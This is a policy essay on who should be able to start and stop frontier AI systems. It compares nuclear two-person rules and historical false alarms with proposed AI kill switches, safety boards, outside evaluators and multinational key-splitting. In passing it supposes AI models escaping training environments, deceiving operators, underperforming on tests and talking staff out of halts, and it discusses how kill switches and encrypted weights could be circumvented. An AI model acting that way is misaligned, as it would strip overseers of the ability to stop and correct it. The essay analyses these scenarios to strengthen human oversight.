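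Blair also saw that, even if the bill passed, the president could still make a disastrous decision alone if the crisis dragged on or changed after Congress had authorised nuclear use. Consent to run an AI system has the same problem if holders give it only once, because a system they approve for one purpose in March may be doing something else by June.

Lieu also sponsors the AI Kill Switch Act, which would let a single cabinet secretary order an AI system to stop. The two bills are consistent, because launching a missile and halting a computer are such different acts that it makes sense to require far more agreement for the launch.

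### Russia's three briefcases

Russia may already require the consent of more than one top official to launch nuclear weapons, though experts disagree about how much consent is needed. Its military doctrine gives the decision to use nuclear weapons to the president. The president and the defence minister each have a briefcase called a Cheget, and the chief of the General Staff probably has one too. A Cheget is a communications terminal that connects its owner to the nuclear command network, unlike the American "football", which contains war plans.

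Ven Bruusgaard (2022) writes in *Understanding Putin's Nuclear Decision-Making* that, according to most reporting, a Russian launch order requires at least two of the three nuclear briefcases, including the president's. Russian Life's *Who Guards Russia's Nuclear Button?* (2025), which describes an investigation by the Russian outlet Dossier Center, says that the holders of the other two, the defence minister and the chief of the General Staff, must both confirm the order. Korda (2020), in *What do Putin's constitutional changes mean for Russian nuclear launch authority?*, is more sceptical that their consent is required, because neither is a nuclear decision-maker under Russian law or doctrine. He thinks their briefcases more likely serve to pass the president's order down the chain of command, perhaps as essential links. According to *Finger on the Nuclear Button*, the briefcases are neither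 necessary nor sufficient to launch the forces, and the General Staff holds the codes.

The best-known use of the briefcases was in January 1995, when a Norwegian research rocket set off an alert on all three. President Yeltsin, his defence minister and the chief of the General Staff followed the rocket's flight on their terminals for some minutes before the crisis ended, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Strategic Command and Control*. The three men evidently received the same warning and could confer, but nobody found out whether either of the other two could have blocked Yeltsin.

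A person whose only role is to transmit an order can block it by refusing to act. But Russia's president appoints both men. In 2022, observers wondered whether Sergei Shoigu, then the defence minister, would object to a nuclear order, and in 2024 Putin replaced him.

### Three officers on a submarine

On 27 October 1962, during the Cuban missile crisis, American destroyers dropped practice depth charges to force the Soviet submarine B-59 to the surface. The Americans did not know that it carried a nuclear torpedo. The submarine's batteries were low, the air inside was stifling, and the crew had lost contact with Moscow.

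Vadim Orlov, who led the radio-intercept team on board, later said the captain, Valentin Savitsky, thought war might have started and ordered his crew to prepare the nuclear torpedo. Savitsky then spoke to Ivan Maslennikov, the political officer, and Vasili Arkhipov, the chief of staff of the submarine brigade, who happened to be on board. The submarine surfaced without firing.

Much of the popular version is uncertain. In it, all three officers had to agree, two voted to fire, and Arkhipov's refusal prevented a nuclear war. Other Soviet submariners have doubted that Savitsky gave the order, and Orlov himself was unsure whether Arkhipov had calmed the captain or the captain had calmed down on his own. It is also unclear whether any rule required Arkhipov's consent, because accounts of the submarines' instructions conflict. Under the formal orders, a captain needed Moscow's permission to use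 the torpedo, but some officers remembered a senior admiral telling them before they sailed that they could use it if attacked. In 1997 Arkhipov said the most dangerous moment came after the submarine had surfaced, when American aircraft fired near it and their searchlights blinded the men on the bridge.

The case is weak evidence that a formal three-person rule works. If Orlov is roughly right, it is better evidence for the value of a senior colleague who answers to somebody else. Savitsky commanded the submarine but could not send Arkhipov away. The three men were still far from independent, because they shared the same heat, noise and lack of news. If all of them had concluded that war had begun, requiring all three to agree would have made no difference.

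### When the second holder can be dismissed

A second holder adds little protection if the first can dismiss them and appoint someone more willing. In October 1973, President Nixon ordered his attorney general to fire the prosecutor investigating the Watergate affair. The attorney general refused and resigned. His deputy also refused and lost his post, and the next official in line carried out the order that evening. A president who wanted a certificate under Betts and Waxman's rule could likewise remove officials until one agreed to provide it.

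Such refusals still have some value because they cause delay and publicity. Nixon's dismissals took several hours and caused such an outcry that he had to accept a new prosecutor. That much attention might ruin a leader's plan to launch a secret first strike or secretly copy a model's weights, but a leader who only wanted to keep an AI system running for another year could probably withstand a few days of bad press.

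Several nuclear states have the same weakness or a worse one. In Wellerstein's comparison, China is believed to require the heads of two committees to start a nuclear launch, but one person heads both. In France, the officer who reportedly holds half of the codes is on the president's staff. Israel reportedly requires the prime minister and the defence minister to agree to a launch, and if one person holds both posts, another minister takes the second role. This rule ensures that two people are involved, although the prime minister may still be able to dismiss the other one.

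Wellerstein describes a proposal from three members of the Union of Concerned Scientists that does better on this test. The first and second in line to succeed the president would both have to agree. These are normally the vice-president and the House Speaker, and the president can dismiss neither. But a Speaker from the opposing party might refuse for political reasons or demand something in return. This matters less for starting an AI system than for stopping one, since most systems can be started later, after politicians have bargained.

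An AI project's rules could protect the second holder without giving the post to a rival. Another body could appoint the holder for a fixed term. If the leader dismissed the holder while a request was pending, the rules could treat the request as refused and bar the successor from reconsidering it for a month. That would remove most of the leader's reason for the dismissal.

The second holder also needs independent information. Shanahan wants officials to disclose any use of generative AI in assessments that support nuclear planning, and warns that an adversary could mislead them with fake audio or video of leaders. If both holders rely on a summary that the frontier system wrote, a second signature adds little. Replacing one holder with a second AI model would not help much if the two models had similar training and flaws.

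### Two to run, one to stop

A state-run AI project could require two people for anything that gives the system more freedom or creates another copy of it. The rule would cover loading the weights, starting a training run, changing the system's instructions or safeguards, and switching off its logs. Copying the weights needs the strictest control, because nobody can recall a stolen copy. The weights could stay encrypted until two officers presented separate keys, and no officer could ever obtain both.

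Requiring two officers to approve a start is a strong safeguard because a thief or a disloyal engineer would have to recruit or deceive somebody else. The delay usually does little harm, since a start can wait until both officers are available. One person cannot turn two keys 12 feet apart at the same time, but in software an administrator who can create accounts or reset passwords can pose as both officers. The rule therefore also has to cover administrators and any change to the list of authorised officers. The Air Force addresses a similar problem by having different people store seals and install them.

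The same rule would do harm if applied to stopping. With the earlier illustrative figures, requiring two holders to agree instead of one would raise the chance of missing a needed stop from 10% to 19%, while lowering the chance of a false stop from 5% to 0.25%. That makes the rule a poor choice wherever a mistaken stop would waste a few hours and a missed one could be catastrophic.

Requiring two people to operate an off-switch would make it harder to shut down a dangerous AI system. Launch consoles have two keys because the launch itself is the dangerous act. A better model for the off-switch is the rule for *blocking* a missile launch, which lets any one crew act at once. Under a similar rule, one AI officer could halt the system, and restarting it would require at least two others, preferably from different organisations.

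If one officer could stop a system alone, a mistaken or bribed officer could cause an outage, which is tolerable for most systems. For a system that helped to run air defences, one officer could be allowed only to isolate part of it or remove its ability to change its own settings, and a complete stop would need a second officer. Designers would have to decide this for each system, and they should expect every agency to claim that its own is an exception.

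### Collusion, coercion, absence and habit

Two officers can conspire to defeat a two-person rule. Managers can make this harder by choosing each pair by lot, but the protection is limited. If two of twenty officers are plotting together and a computer picks each shift's pair at random, the plotters have a 1 in 190 chance of sharing any given shift. With three shifts a day, they would still work together about six times a year. Drawing the two officers in each pair from separate organisations would help more. For copying weights, a project could also require a third person at another site, much as a missile launch needs a vote from another launch centre.

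One holder may also threaten the other. Putting them in separate rooms, or preferably separate cities, makes this difficult. Holders can also have a duress code, which appears to work normally but silently raises an alarm and withholds the permission. Distance doesn't stop an outsider who has taken a holder's family hostage, so the alarm has to go to people who can protect the family. If any one officer can stop the system, an outsider who wants to keep it running would have to silence every officer who might notice the problem, which is much harder than frightening one of a pair.

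Absence is the easiest failure to plan for. Each holder can have deputies, provided that the other holder doesn't choose them. The proposal to require the vice-president's and Speaker's consent would let the president decide alone if the two could not be reached in a reasonable time. Wellerstein sees some merit in this fallback, because it would stop an enemy from paralysing the country by killing one of the holders. But it would also give a leader who expected a refusal a reason to make the other holders unreachable. For running an AI system, treating silence as a refusal would usually be safer, with a fallback only for systems that the country can't do without.

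A two-person rule is most likely to fail because approval becomes routine. Missile crews almost never receive a launch order, but engineers may change a frontier AI system many times a day. Someone who has approved 300 harmless changes will probably not read the next one closely. The Air Force's requirement that each partner be able to recognise a wrong step would help, because it rules out a junior official who signs whatever the specialist hands over. A project could also reserve the rule for important changes and have each officer write a short reason before seeing the other's.

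Even then, managers would not know whether the officers were paying attention unless they tested them. Airport security services add images of weapons to X-ray screens to see whether screeners notice. An AI project could add deliberately faulty requests to the queue, block them from taking effect, and count how many the second officer approved.

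## Staff, monitors and a project board

A second officer can check only the requests that arrive. The engineers who train and run a frontier system are the people most likely to notice it misbehaving. In *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, Hastings-Woodhouse (2025) proposes letting any of these engineers stop the system. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means AI that matches or exceeds people in every kind of thinking. Hastings-Woodhouse imagines that the US government has brought AGI development into a single project under its direct control. The paper covers how to make such a project safer and takes no position on whether creating one would be wise.

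### Who could stop the project and who could restart it

Any member of the technical staff, however junior, could immediately halt a training run if they suspected extreme and imminent danger. They would call a contact person, the only other person needed to carry out the halt. Senior staff would take turns as the contact person. The president could also order an immediate halt, but the order would go through the same contact person because the data centres would be air-gapped, which rules out a remote switch.

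Longer pauses would need approval from increasingly senior people. A civilian-led board of technical experts, with legal powers from Congress, would have final authority and could halt the training or use of a model. It would decide minor, reversible matters by simple majority, but restarting training after a pause would require a supermajority.

The board would also hold run authority in ordinary times. Each model would have to pass a checkpoint before its main training, before the fine-tuning that follows, before staff use it inside the project, and before it gets access to more systems, data or computing power. At each checkpoint, the technical team would present a safety case, which is a structured, evidence-based argument that the next step is safe enough, and a supermajority of the board would have to accept it.

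Hastings-Woodhouse borrows the safety case from industries such as nuclear power. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses American reactors, expects designers to show that a large core meltdown would happen less than once in 10,000 years. Nobody knows how to calculate such a figure for an advanced AI model. Hastings-Woodhouse accepts that a convincing safety case may be impossible for very advanced models, and concludes that pauses will probably be needed.

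The burden of proof therefore falls on whoever wants to continue, which is sensible when a mistake could be irreversible. It also means the board would face its hardest votes when the project had spent a great deal of money and the evidence was still poor. A single government project would avoid the race between companies but would still face competition from other countries.

### One alarm, hour by hour

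Suppose that at 2 a.m. an engineer sees a model in training try to break out of its training environment. On Hastings-Woodhouse's suggested timings, the night might go like this:

1. At 2:00 the engineer calls the contact person, who halts the run. Halting a single run is technically simple, and most of the delay in practice would come from getting permission.
2. By 3:00 the engineer has sent a written justification to two teams. One checks whether the project is following its safety rules, and the other estimates how much risk the project is creating.
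3. By about 7:00, if the threat looks credible, the case has reached the board and a designated senior official in the executive branch.
4. Over the following days the board decides whether to extend the pause. If the technical team wants to restart, it has to present a safety case and win a supermajority.

The arrangement is weakest at 3:00. A pause needs senior approval to last beyond the initial period, so if nobody senior answers, it presumably lapses and training resumes. The system would then restart because an official was asleep, even though the board would have needed a supermajority to restart it. A manager who wanted to continue could avoid that vote by keeping the alarm from reaching the board. It would be safer to leave the system off until a named person ends the pause and records the reason. Once the case has reached the board, only the board should be able to end the pause.

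Hastings-Woodhouse wants staff to resolve most concerns at a lower level, but warns that hasty patches can make bad behaviour worse or teach a model to deceive. An engineer who finds a quick fix might well consider the matter closed, so the risk team should see every alarm, including those that staff withdraw.

It is also unclear who would end a pause the president had ordered. Hastings-Woodhouse expects the president to order pauses in response to events outside the laboratory, such as a crisis with a country alarmed by American progress, and would keep the board out of diplomacy. The board might then judge a restart technically safe while the president still thought it provocative. Requiring both to agree would be cautious, but either could then keep the project shut.

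### The contact person

The engineer's alarm and the president's order both depend on the same contact person answering the phone. If that person is ill, bribed or under threat, both routes fail.

An engineer will get a faster answer from a single contact person than from four people who all have to be persuaded. Rotating the role makes it harder for an outsider to know whom to corrupt. The contact person would also have no dealings with the model while on duty, in case it had become persuasive enough to talk them out of a halt.

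None of this helps on a night when the contact person doesn't pick up. Keeping that person away from the model also makes them rely on other people's accounts of it, including that of a manager who insists the engineer is overreacting. A simple fix would be to put three people on duty in different places, any of whom could halt the run. If each had an independent 2% chance of missing a call, the chance of no answer would fall from 1 in 50 to 1 in 125,000. A telephone outage could still cut off all three, so the engineers also need a way to halt the run from inside the building. The people on duty should have to stop the run whenever they receive a genuine request, and leave it to others to argue about it afterwards.

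Hastings-Woodhouse defends instant halts partly by pointing to a "hard takeoff", the speculative possibility that an AI system improves itself far beyond human ability within hours or even minutes. But a phone call may be too slow to stop something that happens in minutes, so the possibility is a better argument for monitors that stop the system automatically and call a human afterwards.

### Cords, cockpits and building sites

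Toyota designs its equipment to halt automatically when something goes wrong, and anyone on the production line who suspects a threat to safety or quality can pull a cord that stops the line. Construction and manufacturing firms often have "stop-work authority" programmes, which let employees refuse hazardous work without fear of punishment. Airlines train junior crew members to speak up, as part of reforms that followed several fatal accidents in the 1970s.

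Hastings-Woodhouse calls such broad authority "common and effective". The strongest evidence offered is from aviation, where simulations and real events show that accidents often begin with a failure to communicate, particularly from junior staff to senior. This supports the existence of the problem more than it shows that broad authority solves it. Hastings-Woodhouse gives no figures for the defects the cord prevented or the injuries stop-work programmes avoided. Companies continue to accept the interruptions, which suggests they find them worthwhile, but this is little evidence of how well the idea would work in an AI laboratory.

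In *Whirlpool Corporation v. Marshall* (1980), the US Supreme Court confirmed that workers may refuse a task they reasonably fear could kill or seriously injure them. Hastings-Woodhouse notes that this right lets workers stop only their own work. AI engineers are also unlikely to be the people in danger. To give staff a broader right, the project would have to write it into its own rules or ask Congress for it.

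An engineer who halts a run may have only a suspicion about the model's goals, whereas a factory worker who stops the line can often point to the faulty part. Equally expert colleagues may disagree with the engineer. Hastings-Woodhouse expects a project's incentives to favour the people who worry least. Much would therefore depend on how managers treated the first engineer to halt an expensive run over a false alarm.

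### Sabotage and honest mistakes

A spy, or an employee who wanted the project to fail, could halt it and claim to be worried about safety. Hastings-Woodhouse would limit the damage by requiring senior approval for any pause longer than an hour. A more restrictive version would let staff request a pause but not order one, and the compliance or risk team would quickly review each request. Hastings-Woodhouse considers this version riskier, because nobody can rule out a danger that causes harm before the review is finished.

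The one-hour limit stops a saboteur from closing the project for a month with a single call, but a saboteur could still call every morning, or several could take turns. The project could require a senior colleague's support for a second halt on the same grounds, and could log who called each halt. Managers might then use the log to get rid of engineers who call halts often, so somebody outside the management line should decide whether someone called a halt in bad faith.

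Honest mistakes would probably be tolerable. Suppose 500 people can halt the run and each does so needlessly on one day in 10,000, which makes about 18 false stops a year. If staff clear up each one in an hour, the project loses 0.2% of its time. If each one goes to the board and takes three days, it loses 15%. In this example, the speed of the investigation matters far more than the number of people who can halt the run.

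This calculation suits a training run, which can usually resume from a recently saved copy. Hastings-Woodhouse's rules for emergency pauses are mostly about training, but a system already helping to run air defences would need stricter limits on which people could stop it on their own.

### Who sits on the board

Hastings-Woodhouse's model for appointments is the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board, an independent agency that oversees American nuclear weapons facilities. It has up to five members, all experts in nuclear safety. The president appoints them, the Senate confirms them, and no more than three may belong to the same party. The Energy Department has to answer the agency's recommendations but need not accept them, whereas an AI board would have binding powers.

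Hastings-Woodhouse does not fix the size of the supermajority. If it were four votes out of five, three members from the president's party could not restart a system on their own, which would protect against capture. But the board would have "up to five" members, so a president could fill only three seats, all from one party, and that party could then supply any supermajority of the members present. The law should require four votes however many seats are empty. A board of three could not approve anything, which would give the president a reason to fill the other seats. However, this rule would also let a hostile Senate keep the system off by refusing to confirm anyone.

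Choosing the experts is harder than in nuclear safety, because people disagree about what counts as expertise in AI risk. Hastings-Woodhouse cites a survey of 111 AI experts in which most had not heard of basic concepts in catastrophic risk, and respondents' familiarity with those concepts strongly predicted how much risk they saw. The paper proposes selecting members who understand catastrophic risks. That is reasonable, but it means the selection criteria would partly determine how members vote. A president who wanted easy restarts could nominate eminent machine-learning researchers who had never studied the subject, and few senators would call them unqualified. Many of the best-informed candidates might already work for the project.

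The paper responds to worries about concentrated power mainly by limiting the board, as far as possible, to technical safety. Others would decide how to use AI against rivals. Hastings-Woodhouse admits that these decisions are hard to separate, since fear of falling behind could affect how much risk board members accept, and leaves the wider problem of concentrated power outside the paper's scope.

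A narrow remit reduces what a faction would gain by capturing the board, but it would not prevent a captured board from accepting a bad safety case. It also makes another danger worse, because a board that kept to its remit would have no grounds to refuse a leader who was planning a coup and asked for a technically safe, perfectly obedient model.

### Getting a warning to the top

Neither the board nor the president can act on a danger nobody has reported to them. Hastings-Woodhouse suggests copying CRITIC, a system American intelligence agencies set up in 1958 to carry urgent warnings. Tidwell describes its early results in *Notes on the Critic System*, an article the CIA later declassified.

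In 1957 officials studied how warnings had travelled during a crisis between Turkey and Syria. Messages of the kind CRITIC would later carry took an average of nine and a half hours to get from the field to users in Washington, and many important items took more than a day to reach the White House. CRITIC began operating on 21 July 1958. The average fell to about an hour and a half in its first months, and to an hour or less by the end of its first year. Hastings-Woodhouse describes these as delivery times to the White House, but Tidwell measured delivery to intelligence users, who could evaluate a message before passing it on, so the president may have waited longer.

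The target was about ten minutes, and some reporters made it harder to meet by writing too much. One message ran to 3,000 code groups, which would have taken 30 to 50 minutes to send on equipment that handled 60 to 100 words a minute. Another reporter addressed a warning personally to the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, so somebody had to wake him to release it while the proper recipients waited. An AI project could avoid much of this with a short form, a fixed list of recipients and regular drills. The State Department still runs exercises that aim to deliver a test message in under ten minutes.

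Some officials in Washington also expected every CRITIC message to be momentous. Many were fragments that became alarming only when put together, and the reporter in the field could not see the others. Engineers in an AI project would be in the same position. One might notice that a model had started doing unusually badly on certain tests, and another that it had asked for passwords it did not need. Each could dismiss their own observation as trivial unless a third person saw both.

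This is a reason to ask for reports well before anything justifies a pause, as Hastings-Woodhouse recommends. Staff would report at regular intervals, whenever a model showed a capability on a prepared list, and whenever "effective compute" had grown by a set factor. Effective compute is the computing power used in training, adjusted for improvements in efficiency. In 2025, OpenAI's framework used a factor of two, Anthropic's used four and Google DeepMind's used six. Over a 64-fold increase, those rules would trigger six, three and two reports respectively.

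### The officer who doubted the alarm

Shortly after midnight on 26 September 1983, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov was commanding a Soviet early-warning bunker south of Moscow when Soviet satellites signalled that American missiles were on their way. It was a tense period, with the United States about to deploy new missiles in Europe (Forden, Podvig and Postol, *False alarm, nuclear danger*, 2000).

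Petrov had orders to pass such warnings up the chain of command. But the satellites showed only five missiles, which seemed a strange way to start a nuclear war. According to RFE/RL, he did not fully trust the new detection system, and ground radars still showed nothing minutes later. In an interview reproduced by the AI Incident Database, Petrov put the odds that the attack was real at 50-50 and recalled telling his commanders that the alarm was false. But according to an article in the National Security Archive, he did not report the alert at all. Investigators found that the satellites had registered sunlight reflecting off clouds as missile launches.

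Petrov may not have prevented a nuclear war, though people often credit him with it. The Soviet Union had built its forces mainly to absorb an attack and retaliate afterwards, so a warning from his bunker would not necessarily have led to a launch. But the episode does show the value of a second source of evidence, because without the radars he would have had little besides instinct to weigh against the satellite warning.

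AI projects should not train their staff to imitate Petrov. He was right to treat the alarm as false at odds of 50-50, because acting on it might have started a war. But a mistaken stop of an AI model usually delays work by a few hours, so an engineer who sees a 50-50 chance that a model is escaping should stop it. OpenAI's 30-minute rule rightly requires staff to pause if they are still unsure after that time.

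Petrov's superiors praised him, then interrogated him repeatedly and officially reprimanded him for errors in his logbook. Other officers on that watch would have had reason to conclude that it was safest to follow the procedure and leave the judgment to someone else.

### Dissent without an emergency

Not every concern justifies a halt. An engineer might believe for months that the project's safety tests are worthless without ever seeing an alarm. Some government agencies have dissent channels for such disagreements. Hastings-Woodhouse prefers channels that try to resolve the dispute over those that only inform leaders of the dissenting view.

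The NRC's Differing Professional Opinions process is the model. An employee who believes, for example, that a power plant is unsafe can submit a case to a panel of three, who ideally know the subject and work outside the employee's chain of command. The employee can appeal the result. Hastings-Woodhouse would also let a surrogate argue the case to keep the employee anonymous.

Such channels may not work well. Fear of retaliation has often kept people from using them, and some who did use them faced retaliation, even though most agencies forbid it. Hastings-Woodhouse gives no figures on how often an NRC panel has changed a decision. Anonymity would also be harder to keep in a secret AI project, because if only four people know about a fault, their manager can probably guess which of them complained.

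Whistleblower law offers uncertain help. The government's Office of Special Counsel calls legal protection for the use of dissent channels "untested". Contractors are protected if they report a "substantial and specific danger" to public health or safety, but they may find it hard to prove that a model that might deceive its operators next year poses such a danger. Hastings-Woodhouse discusses a proposal to protect anyone who reasonably believes that a disclosure would make a catastrophe less likely. The people running a secret project would have reason to fear a rule that broad, because it would also protect well-meaning people who were wrong. The rule would be easier to accept if disclosures went to officials who had security clearance but did not answer to the project's director.

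### What an outside evaluator could see

A board that relied on the project's own staff for evidence could still miss anything the whole staff had missed or its managers preferred not to mention. An outside evaluator is the obvious remedy. The most relevant recent example comes from a private company. Between 12 August and 29 October 2026, Anthropic gave METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier AI models, benchmark scores for unreleased models, internal training data and time with its researchers. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic could refuse individual requests.

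METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. Most of the team concluded that Anthropic's models were probably improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though a factor of 1.3 or 3 would not have surprised them. The published report gives these conclusions, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence that the evaluators had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers move faster. METR kept the right to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether METR's findings depended on the redacted material.

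The access was still useful. In August Anthropic told the public that AI was speeding up its research "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version of the same document, it said it was plausible that the company had passed that mark. Using the private figures, METR calculated that one indicator implied a factor of 1.97. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risks from the company's July models were low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed its early-warning threshold. In a state project, crossing such a threshold might force the board to vote. A board that had read only the public version would have less reason to ask whether the project had crossed it.

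Anthropic argues in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that some information is commercially sensitive or could help malicious actors, so it gives evaluators deep access and lets them publish their reasoned conclusions. Cotra, who works at METR but was writing in a personal capacity, points out in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026) that there are no settled methods for measuring whether an AI system might try to escape human control. The evaluator's judgement therefore matters a great deal, and outsiders who see only the conclusions and not the evidence cannot tell a careful evaluator from an overly friendly one.

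A secret state project would probably let its evaluators publish less than METR could. Anthropic's redactions rested on an agreement with METR, whereas a government can classify information and prosecute people who publish it. It could also classify the fact that it had redacted anything, or that the project existed. The evaluators would need security clearances, which the government they were evaluating could withdraw. They might see more than METR did and be unable to publish any of it.

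American law already requires some public reporting on other secret work. The Defense Department's inspector general reports to Congress through the defense secretary twice a year, and the reports must become public within 60 days, except for material that could threaten national security. An AI project could do the same, with the full assessment going to the board and a shorter version to the public. METR's right to say that evidence was missing, and whether it mattered, would be worth keeping even in the shortest version. Saying so need not reveal any secrets, and it would warn readers not to rely too heavily on a reassuring summary.

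The board's access matters more for the off-switch than the public's. Hastings-Woodhouse would give board members the same access to data centres, information and staff that on-site contractors have. To use that access, they would need their own evaluators, paid from a budget that the project's director could not cut.

Outside evaluation is also slow. METR had access for 11 weeks, and Brinsa observes that a model may already be helping to build its successor while the public record ends with the previous generation. An investigation like METR's could inform the board's vote at a checkpoint, but it would take too long to help an engineer who must decide overnight whether to shut a model down. If every checkpoint required one, a project with four checkpoints per model would spend 44 weeks waiting, and its director would soon ask the board for an exemption. Keeping evaluators on site permanently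 would shorten the wait, but after a few years they might think much like the staff they check.

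## Keys divided among several states

If other countries hold some of the keys to a frontier system, its off-switch no longer depends entirely on people whom one government appoints. An American president can replace a defense secretary, leave board seats empty or withdraw an evaluator's security clearance, but cannot dismiss the prime minister of Canada. However, sharing the keys also gives foreigners a say over a system the country may need for its own defense, and few governments would agree to that without getting a lot in return.

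### Nine founders

William MacAskill describes such an arrangement in unusual detail in Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026). He calls it "Intelsat for AGI", after the organisation that built the first global network of communications satellites. Its nine founding members would be the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, which already share intelligence as the "Five Eyes", and the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany, which are essential to the supply of advanced chips. The organisation would pay one or more companies to develop AGI, and members would need its approval to train very large models outside the project.

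Half of the project's computing power would be in the United States and the rest in the other founding countries. The leaders of all nine founding countries would have access to kill switches for the data centres. The project would also encrypt the model's weights, so that nobody could read them unless two-thirds of the founding countries agreed. MacAskill wants both safeguards in case the US government takes full control of the data centres after the project has created AGI.

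He does not say outright whether one founder could use the kill switches alone. Requiring all nine leaders to agree would defeat the switches' purpose, because the United States could veto a stop meant to restrain it. So somewhere between one and all eight of the other leaders must be enough.

In a footnote to Forethought's *An international project to develop AGI*, the newsletter version of the proposal, MacAskill concedes that the United States may not accept shared kill switches. A milder variant would give each founder a fixed share of the chips and let it destroy them whenever it thought others were breaking the agreement. If each founder owned the chips on its own soil, the eight allies could destroy half the project's computing power, leaving the United States with the other half. A founder would also hesitate to destroy machines worth billions on a suspicion, whereas it could order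 a halt and apologise if the suspicion turned out to be wrong.

### Who can outvote whom

Votes in the organisation would be proportional to equity. The United States would have 52%, and the other eight founders would share 15%, or just under 2% each. Another 10% would go to all countries that follow the rules, and the remaining 23% would be for sale to other countries, companies and individuals. Most decisions would need a simple majority, so the United States could make them alone. Major decisions, such as deploying a model or releasing its weights, would need two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of two-thirds of the founders.

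The United States could block any two-thirds vote, because everyone else together has only 48%. It would need nearly 15 more percentage points to win one. The nine founders together have 67%, just over the two-thirds threshold. If every share carried a vote and no outsider supported the proposal, one ally with an average share could defeat it.

This check on American power is weaker than it looks, because only countries can vote. If companies and individuals bought the whole 23%, only 77% of the equity would carry votes. The United States would then hold 52/77 of the votes, or 67.5%, enough for a two-thirds majority on its own. The founders would still have to agree separately, but the draft treaty in MacAskill's appendix omits that condition, so anyone using the draft would have to restore it.

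The list of major decisions includes enforcing the organisation's agreements but not stopping a system. Halting a system in response to a violation might therefore count as a major decision. Either way, the allies could not outvote the United States. A workable rule for stopping a system would have to count votes by founder instead of by share.

The table applies the earlier k-of-n formulas to such a rule and keeps the 5% chance that a holder backs a needless stop. For missed stops, it assumes that the United States wants the system to keep running, so only the eight allies might back a stop. Each ally has a 90% chance of backing a needed stop if it decides freely, or 60% if it fears American retaliation.

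| Founders needed to stop | False stops | Missed stops, allies deciding freely | Missed stops, allies under pressure |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | 37% | under 0.001% | 0.07% |
| Two | 7.1% | under 0.001% | 0.9% |
| Three | 0.8% | 0.002% | 5% |
| Four | 0.06% | 0.04% | 17% |

If any one of the nine founders could stop the project, more than a third of false alarms would halt it, and the United States would probably not tolerate that for long. Requiring four founders almost eliminates false stops, but American pressure could then prevent about one needed stop in six. Requiring two or three looks better, particularly if restarting takes six. If two founders stopped the project by mistake, the other seven could then quickly restart it, while any four could keep a dangerous system off.

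The figures hold only if the founders judge independently, which is doubtful. The Five Eyes share intelligence, so one forged report could convince five of the nine founders at once, enough to satisfy every rule in the table. The treaty could require at least one founder from outside that group to support a stop, although a forger who knew the rule would also send the report to an outside founder such as Japan.

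### Splitting a secret

MacAskill suggests dividing the weights using the method Shamir published in 1979. It relies on the fact that two points determine a straight line and one point does not.

Suppose that the secret is the number 7 and that any two of three countries should be able to recover it. Someone picks a random slope, in this case 3, and takes the line y = 7 + 3x. The arithmetic wraps round at 11, as on a clock with 11 hours, so 13 becomes 2. Each country receives one point on the line:

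- Canada: x = 1, y = 10
- Japan: x = 2, y = 2
- Germany: x = 3, y = 5

If Canada and Germany combine their points, they can work out the slope. Over two steps, y changes by −5, which is the same as 6 on this clock, so the slope is 6/2, or 3. Going one step back from Canada's point gives the secret, 10 − 3 = 7. Canada alone learns nothing about the secret, because each possible secret from 0 to 10 has exactly one line through Canada's point, and all of these lines are equally likely.

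A six-of-nine rule works the same way, but uses a curve with five random coefficients instead of a single slope. Six points determine the curve, but five leave every possible secret equally likely. Each share is as long as the secret, so splitting the weights directly would give every founder a file as large as the model. It is much easier to encrypt the weights with an ordinary key, a number of nearly 80 digits, and split the key.

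If six of nine founders must agree to decrypt the weights, any four can block decryption. But if each founder holds one share, six allies could decrypt the weights without the United States. American negotiators would surely ask for extra shares or a second lock that only the United States could open, and either could give it a veto.

Four founders could also make their refusal permanent by destroying their shares. The other five could never recover the key, and the model would be lost unless somebody had kept another copy. Accidental losses are less of a worry, since the project could lose three shares and still open the file.

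Someone also has to create the key, and that person's computer briefly holds all of it. So does any computer on which six founders put the key back together. Cryptographers have ways for several parties to use a shared key without ever assembling it, but the decrypted weights still have to end up on the machines that run the model.

### Once the model is running

Chips need unencrypted weights in their memory to run a model, so splitting the key doesn't protect a copy that is already there. If six of the nine founders decrypted the model on Monday and all nine wanted it stopped on Tuesday, it would keep running until somebody shut down the machines.

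The country where the machines are has an advantage. It can always stop them, whatever the treaty says, because it controls the building and the power supply. If it wants to keep them running, its soldiers can keep foreign inspectors away from a manual switch, and its engineers can cut the line that carries remote stop commands. The engineers can also try to copy the weights out of the chips' memory. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, consider complete shutdown reliable even where monitoring fails, because a facility's operator can cut the power to all its chips from a single point. That reliability depends on the operator being willing to cut the power.

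Confidential computing could reduce the host's advantage by keeping a model unreadable to the owner of the machines it runs on. The Future of Life Institute's *Hardware backed compute governance* describes a proof of concept, built with the start-up Mithril Security, that lets the owner of a valuable model lease it to an untrusted customer. Frontier systems need protection on a far larger scale. According to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, the protection on Nvidia's H100 chip covered one processor at a time, whereas a large training run uses hundreds or thousands.

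The protection may also not withstand a determined government. A state that has the chips in its own building and years to take them apart is about the hardest attacker to keep out. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) judges the security features of current and next-generation AI chips unlikely to be robust, partly because most manufacturers do not have leading outside experts attack their designs. Fixing a flaw later could mean replacing millions of expensive chips.

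Spreading the data centres over nine countries helps only a little. If the United States seized its half of the computing power, it would train the next model more slowly, but it could probably still run the model it already had, because running a model takes far less computing power than training one.

### Chips that wait for several signatures

A host would gain less from seizing the machines if the chips needed regular permission from abroad. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry et al., 2024) proposes sharing control of a "start switch", so that chips would begin a job only after every party had signed it cryptographically. The parties might be regulators, independent auditors or an international body. *Keep the Future Human* (2023) describes a similar scheme in which chips would need signed messages from a certain number of "governors" in a larger group.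 If the permission also expired, as in Petrie's design, the host could not keep a system running by cutting the connection.

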